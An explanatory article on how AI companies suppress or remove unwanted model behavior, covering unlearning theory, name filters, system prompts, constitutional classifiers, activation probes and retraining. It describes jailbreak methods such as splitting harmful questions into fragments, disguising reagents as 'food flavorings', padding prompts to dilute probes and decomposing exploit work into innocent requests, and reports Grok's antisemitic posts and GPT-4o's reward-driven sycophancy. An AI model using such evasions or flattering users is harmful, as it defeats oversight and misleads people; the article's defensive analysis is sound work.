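# How companies remove unwanted behavior from deployed AI models, compared with published unlearning and editing methods

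## What does it mean to remove a behavior from an AI system?

Large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce text that their makers don't want, such as a stranger's phone number, an invented accusation, instructions for making a toxin, or an annoying turn of phrase. Removing such a behavior can mean deleting whatever inside the network produces it, or leaving the network unchanged and blocking the text before it reaches a user. Researchers have worked on deletion for about a decade, mostly under the name "machine unlearning", while companies, as far as outsiders can tell, rely mostly on blocking.

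The model is the trained network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. The system is the model plus everything the company adds to it, including standing instructions, filters, and access rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. So whether "Claude" helps a biologist with a sensitive experiment can depend on which product the biologist uses, even though the network is the same in both.

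### From training data to answer

A company can intervene at roughly seven points between the raw training text and the reply on a user's screen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models released in July 2026, covers most of them.

Removing a behavior starts with the training data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and it cannot memorize a document that is not in that collection. OpenAI filters its pretraining data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers (separate, usually smaller models that sort text into categories) to reduce harmful or sensitive material. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on selected examples or rewards, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant. At this stage OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 not to produce biological, chemical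 or cybersecurity content that breaks its policies.

Engineers can still alter the weights directly after training. Model editing makes a small, calculated change meant to alter one fact or behavior, and many published unlearning algorithms also work on the trained weights. This approach has the least evidence of company use. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of academic experts and data protection regulators convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. The experts agreed that developers did not yet routinely retrain models or adjust weights to unlearn something, and that most relied on suppression filters instead.

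Other interventions happen while the model runs. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A developer can add to these numbers to push the output in a chosen direction, which researchers call steering, or can read them without changing them. OpenAI reads them on the two more capable GPT-5.6 models. When the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content, and then stops or resumes the reply.

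The system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before the user's conversation, is probably the quickest thing to change. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product's prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Companies can also check what the user sends and what the model writes. These checks don't have to end in a refusal. On the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sent flagged queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It reported that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

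Access to a behavior can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI vets life-science organizations that want fuller help with biology, and it restricts or bans accounts that show signs of misuse. It also guards the model's weights against theft.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops an output from appearing while the model remains able to produce it. Removal changes the model so that the knowledge or tendency is no longer in the weights. Filters, prompts and access rules can only suppress behavior because they don't change the weights. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the weights but may teach a model to refuse a question without removing what it needs to answer it.

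Biology gives a good illustration. For a round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, OpenAI switched off its system-level biology filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the model was then highly capable on all of the testers' biology and biosecurity benchmarks. The filters had been hiding a skill. Learned refusals can go the same way. To make GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life scientists, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, with controlled access as the main safeguard. (That model also received new life-science training data, so it is not a clean test of what GPT-5.5 already contained.)

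None of this matters much to an ordinary user of a company's website, who sees only whether the text appears. It matters somewhat more to a determined attacker, because a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safeguards) can bring out what a filter hides. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected to find more after OpenAI had fixed those.

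Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama and run it with no filter, no system prompt and no account to suspend. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that such models cannot carry system-level guardrails on their own, so whoever builds a product on them has to decide whether to add the guardrails again. Only the developer's changes to the weights survive the download, and a little further training can reverse some of them.

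### The retraining standard

Unlearning research grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, notes that this was practical for companies that keep user data in structured form, as when Google dropped links from its search index. Neural networks are another matter, because nobody can find one person's contribution in the weights and lift it out. (Lawyers still dispute whether the article reaches trained models at all.)

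Researchers answered with a counterfactual. Suppose the company had deleted the data first and then trained a new model from scratch. Unlearning succeeds if the altered old model is indistinguishable from that new one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set this out formally. Let D be the training set, F the forget set (the examples to erase) and R = D \ F the retain set, which is everything else. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training on R yields a random draw, Θ_R, from a distribution of possible models, written L(Θ_R). An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on all of D, together with F, and returns a new model Θ′. The unlearning is exact if, for every D and every F,

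L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R).

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable at the scale of a language model, so most work asks only that some chosen distance between the two distributions stay below a tolerance. One popular version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much any single record can affect a result. It requires, for every set A of possible outcomes,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ A] + δ,

and the same again with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no test could come out positive on one model more than about 1.105 times as often as on the other.

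However distance is measured, the standard for comparison is the retrained model. Retraining a very large model is often prohibitively expensive, which is why approximate algorithms exist. An auditor who sees only the weights may also be unable to confirm that a deletion took place because, as Liu explains, two different datasets can produce the same model. For example, removing one point from a set that lies exactly on a line doesn't change the fitted line.

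### What deleting data cannot promise

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars that includes researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argue that even a company that could afford to retrain from scratch after every request could not promise what the new model would output. They separate observed information, which appears in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from that data. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can output that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though neither document says so. A company can delete documents from the training data, but it has no comparable way to delete everything that the remaining documents imply.

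It is hard to delete enough training data to rule out an output without also losing much else. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs, such as those from Disney World, and the generator still produces a recognizable Mickey Mouse. To prevent images of Spiderman, a cautious engineer might end up deleting images of comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue. Users can also put deleted information back by typing it into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as before.

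Filtering a model's outputs does not satisfy a law that restricts what the model can be trained on. Nor does it control how people use the outputs that get through, since a harmless-looking answer can give someone the one missing piece of information they needed to cause harm.

The paper argues from principle, with illustrations, that deleting data does not guarantee the removal of an unwanted output. This does not show that deletion has little effect, and the paper acknowledges that it may make the output less likely. Deletion probably works best on isolated facts that nothing else in the data points to, and worst on anything spread throughout the data.

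Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, with the result judged against retraining without that set. They find that papers on language models also use the term for many other methods. Some of these lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble the model's internal representations of a topic, or overwrite one fact with another. Others train the model to refuse, or put a filter in front of an unchanged model. All of these may be useful, but they are meant to achieve different things, and calling them all "unlearning" obscures the differences.

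The confusion affects measurement. Many tests score a method by how badly the model does on questions about the forgotten topic, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The standard for comparison is a model retrained without the data, which would often get some answers partly right from general knowledge or other sources, so a perfect score is evidence that the method hasn't matched it. A model can also do badly on these questions and still keep abilities it gained from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains on another firm's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must later unlearn them. The company's model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it.

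Yoon and colleagues largely agree that not answering is enough in many products, where the harm comes from users seeing the output, but they deny that this is unlearning. If retraining a frontier model for comparison is too expensive, they say, researchers should name the closest affordable substitute or call their goal something else. That seems fair, but under a strict reading of their definition, anyone working on a frontier model could verify very little unlearning.

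### A habit, a falsehood and a skill

What "removed" should mean depends a good deal on what the company wants to remove, and the standard differs across three cases.

One unwanted behavior is a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread from it to conversations that didn't use it. Because the habit began with a reward rather than a training document, the natural comparison is a model that never received the reward. The habit has been removed when the model uses creature words about as often as the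 comparison model would, without an instruction suppressing them, and can still discuss goblins when asked. By that test, the instruction OpenAI added to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, only suppressed the habit. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature words.

Suppose a chatbot tells anyone who asks that a named private person has an illness she does not have. Bogen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model retrained without someone's records still infers her health from the records of similar people and from details in the prompt. They add that a wrong inference can also do harm. Meeting the retraining standard would do little for her. If the falsehood was never in the training data, the forget set can contain only other documents about her, and Yoon and colleagues accept that a model with less evidence may be more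 inclined to make things up. She wants the statement not to appear, however anyone phrases the question. Blocking aims at that directly, but the filter may have to store her name to catch it. An instruction in the system prompt is riskier still, because it gives the model the sensitive detail, which Liu warns may then leak into replies.

Removing a behavior from the weights would be most valuable for dangerous skills. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. That skill should count as removed only if the model fails at it with every filter off, and still fails after brief retraining on related material. But nobody can list the training documents that produced the skill. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum is enough to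 derive formulas for toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that didn't know high school chemistry. The danger also depends on what the user already knows, which changing the weights can't affect. A workable target might be a model no more useful to an attacker than one that never saw the specialist literature, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as specialist literature.

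### What companies disclose

Most of what outsiders know about company practice comes from system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These cover tests and safeguards at length but training data only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has one sentence on training data, which mentions filtering "to reduce personal information" and gives no detail. Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods but doesn't specify in that passage what the classifiers look for. Neither passage shows whether the company removed, for example, virology papers. The cards are more helpful for distinguishing the model's behavior from the whole system's, because OpenAI runs many evaluations with the outer safeguards off. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts with no safeguard other than its training.

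Post-mortems such as the goblin account give far more detail, including the cause, figures and the fix. Companies publish them voluntarily, though, and may be more willing to publish one about a funny quirk than about something that hurt people. Help pages tend to explain how to make a request rather than what engineers do afterward. Papers by company staff show what those researchers study and believe, but the company's products may not use the methods they study.

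That leaves the 2025 roundtable as the most direct source for the claim that developers were not using unlearning. The account is secondhand and more than a year old, and Gray and Smith list only four attending researchers, all with university posts and one also at Microsoft. A company could have edited its model's weights without any of these documents mentioning it. Companies like to advertise their safeguards, so the lack of any mention is some evidence that they don't use unlearning, but that conclusion remains an inference.

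## How do companies block unwanted outputs without changing the model?

The simplest way to keep a model's text from a user is an exact-match filter, which searches the text for listed strings of characters and intervenes when it finds one. The filter takes almost no compute to run, and an engineer can add an entry in minutes. Because it ignores meaning, it catches harmless text that contains a listed string and misses harmful text that doesn't.

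### Lists of forbidden strings

ChatGPT users came across a list of blocked names around the start of December 2024. When a reply was about to include the name "David Mayer", the chatbot stopped and showed an error message. Users soon found other names that did the same, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier falsely said that Hood had been imprisoned for bribery and falsely accused Turley of sexual harassment, and Hood had threatened to sue. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block. Outsiders had to infer how the tool worked, but a check outside the model probably cut the replies off, since a model that has learned to refuse normally writes out a refusal.

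Blocking a name is a fast and effective remedy for someone whom a chatbot keeps falsely accusing of a crime. But it also blocks true statements that name that person or anyone else with the same name. The filter misses replies that don't use the name, such as one that refers to Hood only as the mayor of Hepburn Shire. Anyone who knows a blocked name can also put it in a document to make the chatbot stop partway through a summary.

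Code assistants apply the same idea to longer passages. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and some of the surrounding code with public code on GitHub. It hides exact and close matches to avoid giving programmers someone else's licensed code. The filter can still miss a function the model has memorized if enough of the variables are renamed. It also hides some suggestions that weren't copied, because some short routines can sensibly be written in only a few ways.

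### Instructions in the system prompt

An instruction in the system prompt can cover meaning because the model interprets it, but it can also go wrong in ways that a list can't. In early July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI took down posts and deleted the instruction. A few days later, it gave a fuller explanation, blaming a larger set of old instructions that an update had brought back into use for about 16 hours. One was to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The company said the underlying language model was not the cause.

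Within days xAI had to change the prompt again. Grok 4, its newest model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found jokes about the July 8 posts and answered "Hitler". When users asked for its opinion on a disputed subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. xAI added instructions to stop both behaviors. Each repair was quick and seems to have worked, but each came after the public had found the problem. OpenAI made the same kind of repair, with much less at stake, when it instructed Codex not to mention goblins.

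Anthropic has measured what a system prompt adds. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with a near-final version of the one used in its chat product. The share of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, which means that failures fell from about 53 in a thousand to about 5. Refusals of sensitive but legitimate requests rose from zero to 0.34%. In many of the failures, the model had refused the explicit request and then carried on into nearby practical detail. It declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, for example, and then explained specifically how to make the injection safer. (The grading was deliberately strict, and many such answers discouraged drug use.)

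The gain was larger in long conversations about child safety, where the share that the model handled appropriately throughout rose from 84% to 100%. Anthropic had found that the earlier Fable 5's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and it largely dealt with this by updating the prompt too.

So a system prompt can prevent much ordinary misuse. But it applies to only one product. Developers who use the same model through Anthropic's API get the 94.67% version unless they write their own safety instructions, which Anthropic encourages. The model also receives the prompt as text, like the user's message, and a cleverly written message can lead the model to disregard the prompt. A company that expects determined attackers needs a check that doesn't depend on the main model following its instructions.

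### Classifiers trained from written rules

Companies can use safety classifiers to block unwanted outputs. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers, after the constitution its engineers write first. This is a set of plain-language rules about what the system may and may not help with. One rule might allow college chemistry homework and forbid the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The engineers use these rules to generate synthetic training data, meaning artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, then train a smaller language model on the examples to score how harmful a text is.

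The engineers then choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent users. In most of its experiments, Anthropic set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When the rules change, the engineers can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The company also offered the public a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field, and participants found one. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless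 queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited it. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful question into fragments, for instance across the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. No fragment looks harmful to the input classifier. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings" so that the answer looks like a recipe to the output classifier.

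Such tricks make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one attack of this general type and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces capability even less.

To fix this, they replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the model's reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. The food flavorings are much easier to recognize as reagents when the classifier also sees the user's instructions. This change raised the safeguards' compute use by half, so they added a first classifier that needs less compute. It screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Escalated exchanges may still go through, so the first stage can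 tolerate frequent false alarms. The final version replaced this first stage with an activation probe, a very small classifier that takes the main model's internal numbers as input.

Red-teamers, people the company pays to attack its system, tested all four designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

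| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone and about 29 times less than the older system. Anthropic puts this at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the classifiers scored real traffic alongside the live product. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third if the baseline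 is instead the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the older system in their own comparison. Differences in the traffic or the threshold could explain why the two baselines differ.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. If the final design had been as weak as the older system, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average. Even then, there would have been one or none about one time in nine. The comparison is also imperfect because the designs guarded different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed partway through. Expert attackers outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

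### Probes that read the model's activations

An activation probe is cheap because the main model has already done most of the work. At each token (a word or fragment of a word), the activations are a list of numbers *a*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

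Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

A probe that can stop a reply partway through is hard to train because it must score each token as it arrives, while each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can share the same harmless opening. If half of the training examples with that opening are labeled "harmful", ordinary training would push the probe's score for it toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so the probe is barely penalized for giving a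 harmless opening a low score. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the production system, the final score for an escalated exchange weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic suggests that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. That may be right, but the red-teamers in those recorded exchanges were trying to beat other defenses, so the live red-teaming of the combined system is better evidence.

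*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and a user can easily paste in a whole codebase. Many older designs average their scores over the prompt. As an invented example, suppose a probe scores each harmful token 10 and each harmless token −1, and flags a prompt whose average is above zero. A prompt of 100 tokens with 20 harmful ones averages 1.2, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is about −0.98 and the probe doesn't flag it.

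Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, also had trouble with long inputs, in their case by flagging too many harmless ones. The researchers changed how the probe combines its scores, because training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. One design, MultiMax, keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scoring rules, so no amount of harmless padding changes the result. Another averages scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which should make a single stray token less likely to trigger the probe.

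The best of these probes came close to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini's public products. They studied only user inputs, not the model's outputs, and they acknowledge that the new designs do little against an attacker who keeps adapting to the defense.

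OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. Cunningham and colleagues describe its 2025 systems as starting with a fast classifier that only decided whether a conversation was about a sensitive topic such as biology, and running a more compute-intensive check if it was. GPT-5.6's safeguards also run a test that takes little compute, on the model's activations, before one that takes more. Three competitors with different models have settled on much the same design, probably because running a large classifier on every message takes too much compute and a small one makes too many mistakes by itself.

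### Why most of the blocked exchanges are harmless

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most of the exchanges a system stops could come from people who meant no harm. Suppose one million exchanges pass through Anthropic's production system. At the rates in the shadow deployment, the probe escalates 55,000 of them (5.5%) and the system stops 500 (0.05%). There is no published figure for how many exchanges in a million are real attempts to build a weapon, so assume ten. If the system catches all ten, they make up 2% of the exchanges it stops, and the other 490 came from people who meant no harm. If it misses some, the share is lower.

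The classifier in this example passes more than 99.95% of harmless exchanges, but most of its alarms are false because harmful exchanges are so rare. Halving the false alarms would raise the share of real ones only from 2% to about 4%. If the million exchanges included a hundred harmful ones instead of ten, and the classifier caught them all, the share would be 20%. The share depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are, which outsiders can only guess.

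A company might reasonably interrupt 490 other users to stop ten would-be poisoners, but it would be less reasonable to treat all 500 as suspects. This is one reason to separate blocking, which can use a less precise tool, from investigation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Anthropic that prompts Claude to rate the safety of the conversation right after each response. The rating takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

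That rate means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, far too many for automatic blocking. It is more tolerable when the result is a priority score for human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. (The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so any mistakes the two share don't show up in it.)

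### One model with two sets of safeguards

Companies can also make false alarms less disruptive to users. Claude Fable does this by falling back to a weaker model when its classifiers are triggered. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. Anthropic tells users when a fallback happens, though Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that users couldn't see.

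The share of sessions with a fallback, under 5%, isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers, which is a rate per exchange. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of sessions with 100 exchanges would include at least one. Fable's classifiers were also meant to catch far more. Earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, while Fable 5 at launch sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8.

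Anthropic said it made the block so broad because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

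This was a poor bargain for biologists, who were paying for Fable and often getting Opus. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, pointed out that nobody had to use Fable, because Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. That is a fair reply to anyone who says the release made them worse off, but it doesn't help a researcher who needed the stronger model.

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that engineers spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now expect Fable itself to interpret lab results or discuss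 symptoms, and clinicians could get more help. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

The update shows how quickly a company can move such a boundary once the classifier is in place, and how much of the original block was caution. But the 85% figure counts fallbacks, and a classifier can produce fewer of those by becoming either more accurate or more lenient. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research (work with both beneficial and dangerous applications). It doesn't report how many such requests the old and new versions miss, so readers can't tell the two explanations apart.

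Classifiers will probably always block some harmless work. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Today, a pharmacologist and a poisoner might ask for help with similar work in identical words. No classifier can tell the two apart from the request alone, which is why Anthropic checks the identity of the people who get Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its November models, reports that the company has kept this arrangement and expanded its verification programs for life scientists and cybersecurity organizations.

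### What the safeguards cost, and how attackers get around them

The safeguards barely lower scores on general benchmarks. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers didn't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with the fallback switched on and still ranked it first on its overall index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

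The loss in ability is almost entirely limited to the blocked subjects. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test using known Firefox flaws. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but its classifiers triggered consistently across every cybersecurity evaluation Anthropic ran. Opus 4.8 answers when they trigger, so Anthropic treats Fable's cybersecurity ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and reports no separate scores. This loss is hard to see in an average over many subjects because most benchmark questions have nothing to do with hacking.

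Fable 5.1 allows some useful work that had been blocked. It looks for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but refuses to look for them in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. It also blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did. Like the biology update, these changes block fewer harmless requests, but they still block some legitimate users.

Before the June launch, members of the public spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that the models had returned with a new classifier that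 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. However, that figure applies to a technique Anthropic already knew about, and the public testing before launch had not prevented the suspension.

Attackers can also avoid asking for anything forbidden. Trajectory Labs, a testing company working for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational and never revealed the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the steps needed to weaponize Fable's output. Anthropic expects, but has not measured, that weaker models could have done about as much without Fable, which would make Fable's contribution unimportant.

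A better classifier may not solve this problem, because each request in such a series can be one the rules rightly allow. The harm appears only when someone combines the answers, perhaps from separate conversations. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

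## How do companies train a bad habit out of a model?

Filters and prompts don't change the model itself, so a company that wants to remove a habit from the model has to change the training. It helps to know what caused the habit. OpenAI's account of the goblins, published on April 29, 2026, describes in unusual detail how the company worked that out.

### Tracing the goblins to a reward

The investigation began after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025 and users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, but it looked again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.

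This time the engineers found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as the rest of ChatGPT's. If the model had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

The Nerdy prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare responses to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, it gave higher scores to the responses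 that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

That reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't obviously account for goblins anywhere else. OpenAI therefore tracked the creature words over the course of training, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The company's explanation is a feedback loop. Responses from reinforcement learning, some with goblins in them, later served as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it receives. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

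OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added the instruction to Codex's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction barred mention of goblins, pigeons and other animals unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", and that it appeared in the prompt twice.

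The diagnosis is convincing because the reward, the measurements during training and the contents of the fine-tuning data are all consistent with it. There is less evidence that the fix worked. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the Nerdy personality was removed, but they may have fallen only because nobody was using the prompt that produced most of them. OpenAI's post includes no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix.

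### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a more serious problem with a reward a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had described the problem more simply as too much focus on short-term feedback.

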